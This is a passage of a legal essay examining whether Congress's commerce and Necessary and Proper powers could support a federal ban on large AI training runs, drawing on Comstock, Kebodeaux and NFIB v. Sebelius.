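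The case for banning a small run far below the threshold is weak. The $73 copy of GPT-2 takes perhaps 30 hours on one rented chip, or about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, which is less than 1/200,000 of the threshold in H.R. 10538. *Ruppert* let Congress draw a line somewhat below the real danger so that officials could enforce the law. That reason seems weak here, because officials can probably tell a hobbyist's computer from a data center. By setting a threshold, Congress would also suggest that its scheme can work without reaching such runs.

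A small run that starts from a powerful open-weight model is different because the finished model keeps most of the original's abilities, and the further training may remove its safeguards. Congress could cover such runs by also counting the operations used to train the original model. It would then have a sensible reason to regulate a very small amount of computing, but the ban would apply to a great many people who only wanted to improve a chatbot.

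## How far from a granted power may a law stand under United States v. Comstock?

A ban on private AI training would be several steps removed from the power to regulate commerce. In *United States v. Comstock* (2010), seven Supreme Court justices upheld a federal law that was about as many steps removed from any power the Constitution lists. Madison thought that long chains of inference could justify any law, and the seven justices disagreed about how to tell a sound chain from a bad one.

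### Confinement after a sentence ends

In 2006 Congress allowed the Department of Justice to keep some federal prisoners confined after their sentences end. The law applies to a prisoner who has committed or attempted sexual violence or child molestation, and whose serious mental illness would make it hard for him to refrain from such conduct if released. Once the department certifies to a federal judge that a prisoner fits this description, he stays in custody until a hearing. If the government proves its case by "clear and convincing evidence", a lower standard than in a criminal trial, the judge orders his confinement. Lawyers call this civil commitment because its purpose is to prevent harm, not to punish.

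The Attorney General must then try to persuade the state where the prisoner lived, or the one where he stood trial, to take charge of him. If neither will, he stays in a federal facility until he is no longer dangerous or one of those states agrees to take him. He can ask for a new hearing every six months.

The case concerned five men in North Carolina. Three had pleaded guilty to possessing child pornography and one to sexually abusing a minor. The fifth faced a charge of aggravated sexual abuse of a minor but was mentally unfit to stand trial. A federal appeals court held that Congress had no power to pass the law, and the Supreme Court agreed to review only that question.

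No enumerated power mentions mental illness or the confinement of dangerous people. The commerce power did not support the federal law either, because sexual violence is not economic activity, and the government never argued that it was. States confine dangerous people under their police power, and 22 of them had laws much like the federal one.

### Breyer's chain

Justice Stephen Breyer wrote for five justices, including Chief Justice Roberts. He pointed out that the Constitution does not mention most federal crimes. It names counterfeiting, treason, piracy and a few others, yet Congress also punishes bankruptcy fraud and theft from the mail, because its rules on those subjects would be worth little without penalties. Breyer's reasoning went roughly as follows:

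1. The Constitution gives Congress a power, such as establishing post offices.
2. Congress may make it a crime to interfere with the exercise of that power.
3. It may build prisons for people who commit the crime.
4. It may run those prisons safely, which includes hiring guards and treating sick prisoners.
5. As the prisoners' custodian, it may protect the public from those who would be dangerous if released.

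Breyer defended the last step by comparing mental illness to contagious disease. If a prisoner had a contagious disease when his sentence ended, the government could surely refuse to release him until the danger passed. Breyer saw no reason to treat a mental illness differently if it threatened others to the same degree.

The five men's lawyers argued that a law passed under the Necessary and Proper Clause could be no more than one step removed from an enumerated power. Breyer answered that the Court had never followed such a rule. In *McCulloch*, Marshall had reasoned from establishing post offices to carrying the mail, and from there to punishing people who rob it. In *Greenwood v. United States* (1956), the Court had gone further and approved the confinement of a mentally incompetent man accused of robbing a post office.

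The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Comstock* (2010) concluded that the Necessary and Proper Clause will sometimes support a law that carries out a power that is itself "no more than necessary and proper". A challenger therefore can't defeat a training ban just by showing that it is more than one step removed from a granted power.

Breyer did not say that every chain would do. He asked whether the statute was "rationally related" to carrying out an enumerated power, and he relied on five considerations together:

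- the Necessary and Proper Clause is broad;
- the federal government had a long history of involvement in the subject;
- Congress had sound reasons for the law, given the government's responsibility for people in its custody;
- the law accommodated the interests of the states;
- the law was narrow in scope.

The legal scholar Ilya Somin called the decision a step toward "a virtual blank check" for Congress and complained that Breyer's opinion was vague on several key points. The second criticism seems fair, since Breyer didn't say how much each consideration counted or whether a law could stand without some of them.

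### Kennedy, Alito and the strength of the links

Justice Anthony Kennedy agreed that a law may stand more than one step from a granted power. He thought a court should look at the strength of the chain connecting them rather than the number of links, and should not accept a connection just because someone can put it into words. Thomas Jefferson had mocked such reasoning in 1800 by comparing it to the nursery rhyme "This Is the House That Jack Built".

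Kennedy was uneasy about the words "rationally related". In due process cases, courts uphold a law if a legislator might have thought it a rational way to deal with a problem. Kennedy wanted more than that from Congress, and he read the commerce cases as requiring "a demonstrated link in fact, based on empirical demonstration".

Kennedy's standard sounds demanding, but one of the cases he cited for it was *Raich*, where he had joined the majority despite O'Connor's complaint about the lack of evidence. Either he had become stricter by 2010, or the standard was less demanding than it sounds.

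Justice Samuel Alito also agreed only with the result. He wrote that the clause does not give Congress "carte blanche", and that a court's ability to imagine an attenuated link to a granted power would not be enough. He found a "substantial link" in this case because the federal government had helped cause the problem. A man who has spent years in a distant federal prison may have no ties left to any state, so no state wants to pay for his confinement. A committee of federal judges had reported such cases in 1945. Alito reasoned that Congress could protect the public from dangers that federal prisons had created.

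Judges who want to limit *Comstock* can draw on these opinions. In *McNutt v. US Department of Justice*, the appeals court reads even Breyer's opinion as describing "a clear chain of causation" rather than a rational-basis test.

### Thomas's objection

Justice Thomas thought the majority should have asked what end the law serves before asking whether it is a sensible means. In his view, that end must be one of the enumerated powers, and helping to carry out another law that Congress passed under its implied powers is not enough. He thought this statute's end was to protect society from sexual violence, which is not an enumerated power.

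Thomas accepted the first four steps of Breyer's chain. A law against mail theft carries out the postal power, and so does the prison that holds the thief. But he thought the connection to a granted power ended when the prisoner's sentence did. The statute did not require any link between the prisoner's original crime and his civil commitment, and the government conceded that nearly 20 percent of the people it had tried to commit had never been charged with or convicted of a federal crime of sexual violence. The statute also did not require a judge to find that the prisoner was likely to break a federal law in the future.

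Thomas also asked what would happen to a law that satisfied only three or four of the five considerations. Scalia joined most of Thomas's dissent, but not the passage that rejected laws whose only function is to support other laws.

### The registration case

Three years later, the U.S. Supreme Court decided how long a federal connection to a former offender could last. In 1999 a court-martial convicted Anthony Kebodeaux, an airman, of a sex offense with a minor. He served three months and left the Air Force. In 2006 Congress passed a law requiring federal sex offenders to register wherever they lived, including those who had already completed their sentences. Kebodeaux moved from El Paso to San Antonio in 2007 without updating his registration, and a federal court sentenced him to a year and a day in prison.

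The appeals court reversed his conviction by ten votes to six, reasoning that the government had released him unconditionally and no longer had authority over him. In *United States v. Kebodeaux* (2013), the Supreme Court disagreed, again by 7–2. Breyer found that an older federal registration law had applied to Kebodeaux when he committed the offense. Congress could attach a duty to register to a military crime under its power to regulate the armed forces, and could later modify that duty. Breyer did not go through his five considerations one by one again.

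Breyer also mentioned that registration helps protect the public, which worried Roberts enough that he wrote separately. Roberts agreed that Congress could impose registration as a consequence of breaking military law. But he thought public safety benefits were "neither necessary nor sufficient" to justify it, and he feared that careless readers would take Breyer's opinion to recognize a federal police power, which "does not exist". He wrote that even a past federal conviction does not give Congress a permanent interest in protecting the public from what the offender does within one state. In *Details*, a summary for SCOTUSblog, Gottlieb (2013) described Alito's separate opinion as similar.

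In *United States v. Kebodeaux* (2013), the dissenters thought the Court had abandoned the limits it set in *Comstock*. The government had conceded in *Comstock* that it could not commit someone who had left prison and finished any period of supervision. Kebodeaux, Thomas wrote, had been a free civilian for years when Congress passed the new law.

Scalia's dissent in *Kebodeaux* is particularly relevant to a training ban. He repeated his view from *Raich* that when Congress has authority to act, it has every power needed to make that action effective. But he denied that Congress had designed the new registration law to carry out the earlier one, and he doubted that the earlier one was valid. Scalia voted against the federal law in both *Comstock* and *Kebodeaux* without giving up the theory he had used to uphold one in *Raich*.

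In *The Shadow Powers of Article I* (2014), the law professor Alison LaCroix argued that the Court's growing attention to the Necessary and Proper Clause since *Raich* had tended to narrow federal power. Although the government won both *Raich* and *Comstock*, the opinions contain much language that a later court could use against Congress.

### The five considerations and a training ban

Suppose Congress banned every training run above a compute threshold, public or private, as part of a licensing or supply-chain scheme. The breadth of the Necessary and Proper Clause would help the government defend the ban, but it helps defend any federal law, so it does little to show whether this one is constitutional.

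**History.** Congress has very little history of controlling AI development. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's list of bills, includes proposals on copyrighted training data and fraudulent online advertisements that had not advanced past introduction by August. In 2023 President Biden required developers to report very large training runs, but he did so by executive order, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In the release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, Casar complains that AI faces less regulation than a food truck, which would help a ban's challengers argue that this history is lacking.

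The government would prefer to describe the subject as dangerous technology, as the sponsors did in comparing AI to nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government a monopoly on producing fissionable material, and in 1954 Congress began to let private companies run reactors under license. This history is a good precedent for strict federal control of a technology that could kill many people, but a weaker one for AI training, because Congress was regulating a scarce physical material and taking over from the government's own wartime program, whereas private companies developed modern AI largely by themselves.

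The history Breyer cited in *Comstock* was much more specific. Congress had provided for confining mentally ill federal prisoners since the 1850s, and a 1949 law already covered many of the same people after their sentences ended, so he could call the new statute "a modest addition". A training ban would be more than a modest addition, whichever history the government chose.

Still, Breyer treated a history of federal involvement as helpful but not required. If it were required, Congress could never have begun to regulate aircraft. Congress could also build such a history by first requiring registration and testing, and *Kebodeaux* suggests that courts will view a change to an existing federal duty more favorably than a new one. But this would delay a ban, and people who expect superintelligence soon would not accept the delay.

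Congress has plausible reasons to think that private training would undercut a regulation of the AI market, but the sound reasons in *Comstock* depended on custody. The government was already holding the prisoner lawfully and had to decide whether to let him go. A firm training a model in-house is not in custody, and under a bare ban it would have had no dealings with federal regulators before it broke the law.

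A company that has a federal charter or has registered its chips is somewhat closer to the prisoner's position, and a forbidden model that the government has already seized is closest. If the ban is valid, *Comstock* would readily support the part of H.R. 10538 that has a federal department supervise the destruction of superintelligence, but that support does not help show that Congress may forbid the training.

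**State interests.** The prisoners' statute let a state take over a prisoner at any time. An equivalent rule for AI would let a state take over the supervision of training within its borders. That would defeat the ban, because developers would move to the most lenient state. Sanders and Casar mention no role for the states in their summary of the bill, but they could give the states a smaller role without weakening the ban. The federal law could leave stricter state laws in force, require the department to consult a state before closing a site there, and allow state attorneys general to enforce the ban.

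A bill in the U.S. House, the *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act* (2025), would instead temporarily block certain state laws that restrict AI in interstate commerce. A training ban combined with such a rule would do badly on this consideration, although it might fit Alito's reasoning better. If the federal government had stopped the states from protecting their residents, it could argue that it had to protect them itself. But a court might not let Congress justify the ban by a gap in protection that Congress had created.

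The states might support a ban. In *Comstock*, 29 states told the Court they favored the federal law, partly because confining such a person cost about $64,000 a year and they preferred that the federal government pay. Thomas replied that Congress's power does not expand because the states want it to, and he dismissed the states' right to take over prisoners as "window dressing".

A comprehensive ban seems to lack the narrow scope of the prisoner statute in *Comstock*. The government had used that statute against 105 people out of more than 188,000 federal inmates, about one in 1,800, and could not use it against anyone outside federal custody. H.R. 10538 would apply to every person and company in the country.

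*Raich* seems to favor a broader law, because the larger-scheme argument is stronger when Congress regulates a whole market. The two cases are compatible if the scheme is broad and the ban inside it is narrow. Congress could regulate the general trade in chips and models while forbidding only a small class of training runs. The ban would be comprehensive within that class, with no exemption for private or local runs, but still narrow because few developers could afford to train anything it covered.

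A high, fixed compute threshold would support that argument. The precursor test in H.R. 10538 would undermine it, because the test may cover systems that many businesses already use. The secretary's power to adjust the threshold would also undermine it, unless the statute set a minimum. Even then, a challenger could argue that forbidding a whole line of technological development is a major step, however few companies it affects. Breyer did not need to consider that problem, because the prisoners' statute affected few people and changed little.

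The ban is weaker than the law in *Comstock* on all five of the Court's considerations except the breadth of the clause. That probably does not invalidate the ban, because the Court did not apply these considerations in *Raich* and did not work through them in *Kebodeaux*. The government would do better to rely on *Raich* for its main argument and cite *Comstock* to show that a law may stand several steps from a granted power.

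### The ban's own chain

The chain for a training ban would look something like this:

1. Congress may regulate the trade in AI models among the states.
2. It may therefore forbid companies to sell certain models across state lines.
3. It may forbid them to train those models for sale, because training supplies the forbidden trade.
4. It may forbid training for internal use, because some of the resulting models would reach the market anyway.
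5. It may forbid all training above a compute threshold, including harmless runs, because officials cannot judge the danger of each model separately.
6. It may punish violators and take control of what they have trained.

This is about as long as Breyer's chain, but every step in his chain after the crime itself involved someone who had already come under federal authority through an arrest or conviction. The training ban would apply to firms that have never entered the market.

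Breyer would probably have accepted the step from training for sale to training for internal use, since Congress could reasonably believe that some private models would be sold or copied. The compute threshold is the greater risk under his approach, because the government could no longer describe the ban as narrow if the threshold were low enough to catch thousands of harmless projects.

Kennedy would find the fourth step the weakest because it involves a factual prediction. He would want evidence that firms that train models for their own use actually release, sell or lose them. The incidents the government can cite so far might not satisfy him.

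The same step would be in question under Alito's test, though his test might be easier to satisfy. A single leaked copy of a model's weights could supply the whole market, so the link could be substantial even if leaks were rare. But on Alito's account, the federal prisons created the danger in Comstock, and Congress did not create the danger here in that way. It is hard to know how much his vote depended on the prisons' role.

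Scalia would have asked whether Congress designed the training ban to make the market rules work. If the sponsors wrote the ban first and added a few sales rules later, his dissent in *Kebodeaux* suggests he might have voted to strike it down, even though they would be relying on his own concurrence.

Thomas would stop at the beginning of the chain, doubting that the law's end was to regulate trade. In *Kebodeaux* he quoted the registration law's statement that Congress had acted "to protect the public from sex offenders" and treated it as evidence that the law carried out no enumerated power. The official title of the data center bill in the U.S. Senate refers to legislation that "safeguards the public from the dangers of artificial intelligence", and the sponsors of H.R. 10538 use nearly the same phrase to explain why they want a new department. The sponsors could replace this language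 with a statement about interstate trade, but Thomas might then suspect a pretext.

Roberts's concurrence makes the fourth step difficult even for a court that rejects Thomas's approach. The government could argue that private training must stop because private models would reach a regulated market, or because they might kill people wherever the models are. The second reason is more alarming and probably closer to Congress's thinking. But Roberts wrote that a general power to protect the public from former sex offenders would be too great for Congress to hold by implication. A general power to decide which inventions are too dangerous to build would be even greater.

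## When is a necessary law not "proper"?

A law can help a valid federal scheme and still be improper because Congress claimed too much power in passing it. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), the government defended a duty to buy health insurance with much the same argument it would use for a ban on AI training, and five justices rejected that argument. Some of their reasoning applies only to laws that compel people to act, but some could also count against a training ban, which forbids an action.

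### The duty to buy insurance

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 barred insurers from refusing customers because of their health (guaranteed issue) or charging them more because of it (community rating). Nobody in the case disputed that Congress could impose both rules, since selling insurance is commerce.

The rules let healthy people wait until they fell ill to buy insurance, because no insurer could turn them away or charge them extra. If many healthy people waited, insurers would have mostly sick customers and would have to raise their prices, which would drive away more of the healthy. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg noted that seven states had tried such rules in the 1990s without requiring everyone to buy insurance, and that premiums had soared. Congress therefore required most people to have insurance or make a payment with their taxes, a requirement that became known as the individual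 mandate.

Twenty-six states, a small-business association and several individuals challenged the insurance mandate. The government argued first that uninsured people, taken together, have a large effect on the health care market. It then argued under the Necessary and Proper Clause that Congress could require people to buy insurance because Congress could regulate insurers, and its new rules for them would not work unless healthy people bought insurance. This was the larger-scheme argument, for which the government cited *Raich*. The government had stronger factual support than defenders of a training ban would have, because seven states had already shown what happened to such rules without a mandate.

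### Roberts's answer

Chief Justice Roberts began with the commerce power, which in his view "presupposes the existence of commercial activity to be regulated". The Constitution gives Congress separate powers to coin money and to regulate its value, and the power to coin money would be unnecessary if regulating something included creating it. The mandate applied to people because they were not buying insurance. But people leave many things undone every day, and any omission shared by enough people will affect some market. Roberts thought the government's theory would let Congress order people to buy vegetables, since bad diets also raise the cost of health care.

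The government replied that nearly everyone needs a doctor eventually. Roberts answered that Congress may anticipate the effects of an economic activity, but may not regulate people "not currently engaged in commerce" because it expects them to engage in it later.

He then turned to the Necessary and Proper Clause. He agreed that courts should defer heavily to Congress on whether a law is necessary. But he read *McCulloch* to mean that the clause covers only incidental powers, not any "great substantive and independent power". He also said that a law that undermines the structure of the government is not proper.

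Roberts described the laws that the Court had upheld under the clause as "derivative of, and in service to, a granted power", and gave three examples. The men in *Comstock* were already in federal custody. The law in *Sabri v. United States* (2004) made it a crime to bribe officials of local bodies that received at least $10,000 in federal money, even if the bribe had nothing to do with that money. The law in *Jinks v. Richland County* (2003) suspended state deadlines for filing certain claims while those claims were before a federal court. Each law applied to someone who already had a connection with the federal government, through a prison, a grant or a lawsuit.

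Roberts wrote that the mandate would instead let Congress "create the necessary predicate to the exercise of an enumerated power". Congress needs commercial activity to regulate, and here it would create that activity by ordering people to engage in it. Congress would no longer be limited to regulating those "who by some preexisting activity bring themselves within the sphere of federal regulation". Roberts concluded that even if the mandate was necessary to the insurance rules, such an expansion of federal power was not a proper way to make them work.

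Roberts thought *Raich* was different because the growers there had asked only for an exemption from a drug law they accepted as valid, and he did not think refusing the exemption required a great independent power. This is probably the most useful passage in his opinion for a defender of a training ban.

The law professor McConville (2016), in *The (Not So Dire) Future of the Necessary and Proper Power*, objects that Roberts never examined how the mandate related to the rules for insurers. Roberts considered the mandate in isolation and found that it did not regulate commercial activity. But Congress turns to the Necessary and Proper Clause only when the commerce power is not enough by itself, so that finding should not have settled the matter.

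LaCroix makes a related criticism. Roberts asked whether a person already had some tie to federal power, much as a court asks whether it has jurisdiction over a defendant, whereas Marshall had asked whether the law was connected to a granted power. LaCroix doubts that the Second Bank could have passed a test like Roberts's, since it had no tie to the federal government until Congress created it. Her criticism seems right as a reading of *McCulloch*, but it would not help a lawyer much before a judge who meant to follow Roberts.

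### The joint dissent and Ginsburg

Justices Scalia, Kennedy, Thomas and Alito would have struck down the whole act. In a joint dissent, they wrote that a law exceeds the Necessary and Proper Clause if it violates "the background principle of enumerated (and hence limited) federal power", even if it does not act directly on the states. Thomas had made a similar argument in *Raich*, where, as Barnett recounts, he accused Congress of using an incidental power to subvert "basic principles of federalism and dual sovereignty". No other justice joined him then.

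The joint dissent distinguished *Raich* partly on the ground that the drug law forbade people to grow and possess something, which Congress had often done before. Ordering people to buy things, it reasoned, would take federal power into a new field, so large that the commerce power would become "a general authority to direct the economy".

Second, the dissenters described the bans in *Raich* as the only practicable way to enforce the ban on interstate traffic, because officers could not tell local marijuana from the rest. They compared these bans to one on selling any trophy from an endangered animal, even a trophy taken before the species was protected, since old and new trophies look alike. By contrast, they said, Congress had "many ways other than" the mandate to hold down insurance premiums, such as letting insurers add a surcharge for people who signed up late or denying those people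 part of a tax credit.

This second distinction is stricter than the majority's test in *Raich* or Scalia's. It is also hard to reconcile with *Jinks*, in which Scalia wrote for a unanimous Court that a law need not be "absolutely necessary" to the power it serves. Roberts did not adopt it, so it had only four votes. If a majority adopted it, the government would have to show that inspection, registration and chip controls could not achieve the same end as a training ban.

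Ginsburg, writing for four justices on this point, thought the mandate was plainly a useful means to a valid end. She argued that the Court's earlier decisions about propriety had protected states from federal orders, while the mandate applied directly to individuals. She also pointed out that the Court had accepted implied powers to imprison people and to create a national bank, and that Roberts had not explained why requiring insurance was a greater power than those. She wrote that his instruction to the lower courts was in effect "You will know it when you see it," and questioned how a judge could tell an independent power from a derivative one.

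The joint dissent also objected that, when asked at oral argument, the government could not name any federal control over private conduct that its theory would rule out, apart from those barred by the Bill of Rights or other express prohibitions. Ginsburg drew a limit from *Lopez* and *Morrison*, under which Congress may not regulate noneconomic conduct that has only a remote effect on commerce and that states have traditionally governed.

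Both complaints seem fair. Roberts had a sensible worry but offered no test that a trial judge could apply with confidence. The government did not explain well where its otherwise workable theory ended. A lawyer defending a training ban should expect to be asked about the limits of that power and have an answer ready.

### Whether any of this is binding

The mandate survived because Roberts and the four justices in Ginsburg's group agreed that the Court could treat the payment as a tax, which meant that people could lawfully go without insurance as long as they paid. That result makes it hard to tell whether the rest of Roberts's reasoning is holding or dictum. Lower courts must follow a decision's holding, the reasoning on which its result depends, but dictum, a remark that the result did not need, binds nobody. Since the government won on the tax question, the discussion of commerce and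 propriety looks like dictum. No other justice joined that part of Roberts's opinion, and the four dissenters agreed with most of its substance but wrote separately.

Solum (2013), in *How NFIB v. Sebelius Affects the Constitutional Gestalt*, argues that it is a holding, though a narrow one. Part of his evidence is a sentence in the section on taxes, which Ginsburg and three other justices did join. The sentence begins "The Court today holds" and says that the Constitution protects people from regulation under the Commerce Clause "so long as we abstain from the regulated activity". The four justices rejected this idea at length elsewhere, so it is strange that they signed the sentence. Solum thinks it unlikely that they overlooked it or accepted it as part of a compromise.

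He relies more heavily on Roberts's account of his own reasoning. Roberts said the statute read more naturally as a command than as a tax, and that he would have upheld it as a command if the commerce power had allowed it. Roberts reached the tax question only because the commerce power did not. On this account, the commerce ruling was a step toward the result.

Mark Tushnet, another law professor, replied that the step was optional, because Roberts could have called the commerce question difficult and adopted the tax reading to avoid it. Solum answers that judges could nearly always have reached the same result by different reasoning, so if that made their reasoning dictum, hardly any case would have a holding.

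Solum also imagines that Congress replaces the payment with a criminal penalty. Nobody could then call the mandate a tax, and a trial judge would have to decide whether *NFIB* made it invalid. Solum thinks the judge would have to follow Roberts because of a rule for cases in which no single explanation for the result has five votes. Under that rule, the narrowest position among the justices who voted for the result controls. The rule is hard to apply here because the four justices who voted with Roberts rejected this part of his reasoning.

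Other scholars divided similarly. McConville records that Barnett regards the commerce and propriety rulings as holdings, while Jerry Mashaw calls them "pure dictum". Among the early appeals court decisions that Solum collects, the Sixth Circuit treated the commerce ruling as a holding and the Ninth Circuit noted the disagreement. The Second Circuit assumed that the rule applied but found that the law before it regulated activity.

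This dispute matters less for a training ban than it might seem, because even on Solum's view, the holding covers only laws that force people to take part in economic activity. The warning about great independent powers is a greater threat to a ban, but it is less clearly part of the holding, because the sentence that begins "The Court today holds" refers to the Commerce Clause and does not mention the Necessary and Proper Clause.

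Judges can still adopt the warning if they find it persuasive. The appeals court in *McNutt v. US Department of Justice* quoted it when striking down the ban on home distilling, and called *NFIB*'s account of the clause "directly on point" for a case about the taxing power.

McConville expects this sort of reasoning to have a limited future. She argues that the justices wanted to restrain the commerce power and limited the Necessary and Proper Clause only to do that. A year after *NFIB*, seven justices upheld the registration law in *Kebodeaux* without citing *NFIB*. She predicts that Congress will keep its usual latitude when it uses the clause with other powers, but will face closer scrutiny when it uses the clause with the commerce power and either chooses an unusual means or regulates local, noneconomic activity. A training ban would be an unusual means, and a court might also consider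 an in-house training run noneconomic.

### Lawson and Granger's test

Somin (2012), in *The Individual Mandate and the Proper Meaning of "Proper"*, writes that in the 220 years before *NFIB*, the Supreme Court had produced nothing close to a comprehensive analysis of what makes a law improper. The only laws it had struck down as improper were ones that interfered directly with state governments. The law in *Printz* ordered local officers to run checks on people buying handguns, and the law in *Alden v. Maine* (1999) let private citizens sue states in the states' own courts without their consent.

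In *The "Proper" Scope of Federal Power* (1993), Gary Lawson and Patricia Granger argued that "proper" concerns jurisdiction, so a law is proper only if it stays within the area that the Constitution assigns to Congress. They found that founding-era Americans often used the word when discussing which institution held which power. The *McNutt* court relies on them for this history and quotes Alexander Hamilton's remark that a law's propriety depends on "the nature of the powers upon which it is founded".

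Under Lawson and Granger's reading, Congress could choose how to regulate subjects within its enumerated powers, but could not regulate other subjects just to make those regulations work better. They accepted that this made the wheat penalty in *Wickard* improper. A ban on the in-house run would be improper too, unless a court decided that training a model for one's own use is itself commerce.

McConville objects that this makes the clause almost useless, since a Congress with direct power over a subject would not need it. She argues that if Lawson and Granger are right, *Comstock*, *Raich* and many other decisions are wrong. Lawson and Granger could answer that punishing a mail thief, an example from *Comstock*, is a way of running the mail, while growing wheat for one's own chickens is a different subject from trade. But McConville's view clearly better describes the law that courts now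 apply.

Lawson later offered a less sweeping version of this argument with Kopel. In *Bad News for Professor Koppelman*, they argue that the clause gives Congress only powers that are subordinate to, or less "worthy" than, those the Constitution lists. They say a power to make people buy a product is at least as important as a power to regulate insurers' prices, so it cannot be incidental to that power. Roberts reasoned similarly the following year.

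Koppelman (2012), in *Bad News for Everybody*, replied that even in Marshall's day people were deeply uncertain how to apply the distinction between principal and incidental powers to Congress, and that it is harder now. He feared that judges who tried would strike down large parts of federal law more or less at random. A training ban illustrates the difficulty, because there is no obvious way to compare the power to stop a company from running a computation with the power to regulate what it sells.

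### Forbidding and compelling

A training ban easily avoids the main objection to the insurance mandate, because a firm can comply by doing nothing or by using its chips for something else. Roberts noted that even the farmer in *Wickard* was "actively engaged in the production of wheat", and the firm in the in-house run is likewise actively producing a model. The joint dissent also helps the government, because it treated the bans on growing and possessing marijuana as a familiar use of federal power.

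But some of the rules around a ban would require action. A licensing scheme might make developers submit plans, keep records and admit inspectors. Those duties seem safe because they would follow from something the developer had chosen to do, as the record-keeping duty in *Darby* did. After *NFIB*, the Ninth Circuit rejected a defendant's argument that the federal duty of sex offenders to register was also an individual mandate.

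A duty to register chips that a firm already owns is closer to the limit of what is proper. Suppose a company bought several thousand chips years ago and left them in a warehouse. It could argue that Congress is regulating it for doing nothing. The government would reply that buying and keeping the chips is enough activity, and it would probably win, because ordering the owner of a regulated product to report it is very different from ordering someone outside the market to buy one. But Congress could easily avoid the dispute by requiring registration only when an owner sells the chips, moves them or switches them on.

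### A power over research

Roberts's other objection is more serious for a ban. A ban wouldn't require anyone to buy anything, but Congress might still be claiming a great independent power to decide what people may investigate and what they may compute on their own machines. The Constitution lists no such power. It lets Congress "promote the Progress of Science and useful Arts" by granting patents and copyrights, but that is a weak basis for a power to stop such progress.

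Whether the ban involves such a power depends on how a court describes it. If the court sees a power over research, that power seems at least as great as the power to regulate commerce. If the court sees only a ban on making something that Congress has already banned from sale, the ban seems an ordinary incident of regulating trade. Ginsburg complained that Roberts had given judges no way to choose between descriptions like these, and his opinion would not settle the matter here.

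A judge would probably be influenced by how much of the statute would remain valid without the training ban. Roberts stressed that the growers in *Raich* had conceded that the drug law was valid as a whole. An AI company would not make that concession. It would more likely bring a facial challenge, arguing that the ban was the whole point of the statute and the market rules were incidental. That argument would be harder to make against a law that would license chip sales and model access even if no one ever attempted a prohibited training run.

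The second is where the government's reasoning would stop. In *McNutt*, the home distillers said that the government's theory "invites a question: what cannot be banned?", and the court agreed that the theory had no limit. A government lawyer defending a training ban could propose that Congress may forbid people to make a thing only when it has validly restricted trade in that thing and finished copies would be likely to escape the restriction. That rule would not reach weather forecasting, drug design or most other work people do on large computers. It would do little to limit bans in general, since Congress could meet its conditions for a ban on growing tomatoes, but *Raich* already allowed about as much.

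A ban on research into better training methods would be harder for the government to defend. A mathematician who finds a way to get more ability from each operation undermines a compute threshold more surely than most private training runs would. The larger-scheme argument would therefore seem to let Congress forbid that research too, even when it is done with pencil and paper. Few judges would accept this result, and some might take it as a sign that the argument itself is flawed. The drafters should leave research on methods out of the ban and lower the threshold when necessary. The government could then say that it was regulating a product and had left inquiry free.

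### A product that nobody sells

Roberts wrote that the power to regulate commerce presupposes that some commerce exists. Companies do not yet sell superintelligence, and if the ban worked they never would, so Congress would be regulating a trade before it began. The *McNutt* court made a similar point about taxes. Relying on an 1867 decision, it held that the taxing power "reaches only existing subjects" and so could not justify stopping people from making the thing Congress wanted to tax. But the court also quoted Roberts's remark that the taxing power gives Congress less control over behavior than the commerce power does, so its reasoning does not apply directly to the commerce power.

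The objection depends on treating superintelligence as a separate product with its own market. The government would say that superintelligence would be the next and most capable product in the existing market for advanced AI models. Congress regulates unreleased products in other industries. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company must notify the Environmental Protection Agency before it manufactures a new chemical, and the agency can forbid the manufacture. The rules cover chemicals that a company makes for its own use, except small quantities for research. This is one of the closest existing parallels to a ban on an in-house training run, although the Supreme Court has not ruled on whether Congress had the power to apply the rules to chemicals made for a company's own use.

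The sponsors of H.R. 10538 weaken this reply when they compare superintelligence to nuclear weapons. Stressing that it would be unlike anything people have built makes it harder to see as a newer version of a product already on sale. A statute that ranked all advanced models on a single scale would be better evidence that they belong to one market than any congressional finding.

Even so, the firm doing the in-house run is not in the market for models. The government could predict that the firm will sell its model one day, but Roberts refused to accept a similar prediction about people who would eventually need a doctor. The government's better argument is that the firm is already training a model. Congress would be regulating that training and anticipating only its effects, which Roberts said it could do.

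The market for chips better meets his demand for some "preexisting activity", because the firm entered that market when it bought its hardware, whatever it plans to do with the model. But a purchase cannot give Congress power over every later use of a product, or Congress could regulate whatever people write on a laptop. The argument therefore works best if the ban is part of a scheme that regulates the supply chain.

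Cloud computing supports the ban in a different way. The firm rents nothing, so it is not part of that market either. But if Congress forbade cloud companies to rent out computing power for training above the threshold, developers that could afford their own chips would have a reason to avoid the rule by training in-house. A ban on private training would prevent that, and the commerce it protected would be a rental business that exists today.

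A court that took these markets seriously should reject the objection if the statute actually regulates them. The objection is strong against a bare ban on superintelligence, because Congress would be relying on a trade that had never existed and that it meant to prevent.

### State governments and individual rights

A training ban could meet all these objections and still be improper if it commandeered state governments. After *Printz*, Congress could not make state police search data centers or order state utility regulators to report customers who use suspicious amounts of power. It also could not order state legislatures to pass their own training bans. It could send federal inspectors, pay states that chose to help, or let state attorneys general bring cases if they wished.

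State universities own some large computers, and Congress could bar them from training covered models under the same ban that applies to everyone else. In *Reno v. Condon* (2000), the Court upheld a federal privacy law covering state motor vehicle departments because the law regulated states as owners of databases and did not require them to regulate their own citizens. But under *Alden*, Congress could not use the commerce power to let a private citizen sue the university for damages in state court without the state's consent.

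Individual rights also limit the ban. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Running a training program on thousands of chips looks more like conduct than speech, so the government would have a fairly good defense of the ban itself. It would have more trouble defending a rule against publishing the code or a paper explaining how it works. Owners of models that were lawful when made might also demand compensation if the government destroyed their weights.

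The criminal penalties raise a separate problem because due process requires a criminal law to give fair warning of what it forbids. A fixed compute threshold gives clear warning, but the precursor test in H.R. 10538 does not, because an engineer would have to guess whether a partly trained model's abilities met it.

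## How have lower courts applied the larger-scheme argument?

Federal appeals courts have applied the larger-scheme argument to homemade machine guns, illegal images on a floppy disk, and spiders and beetles in Texas caves. The government eventually won all of these cases, although it had lost the first two before the Supreme Court decided *Raich*.

### Homemade machine guns

Robert Stewart sold kits of rifle parts on the internet and through a national gun magazine. Federal agents searched his home and found 31 firearms, including five machine guns he had built. He was convicted on five counts under a 1986 law that bans possessing or transferring machine guns, except those lawfully owned before it took effect.

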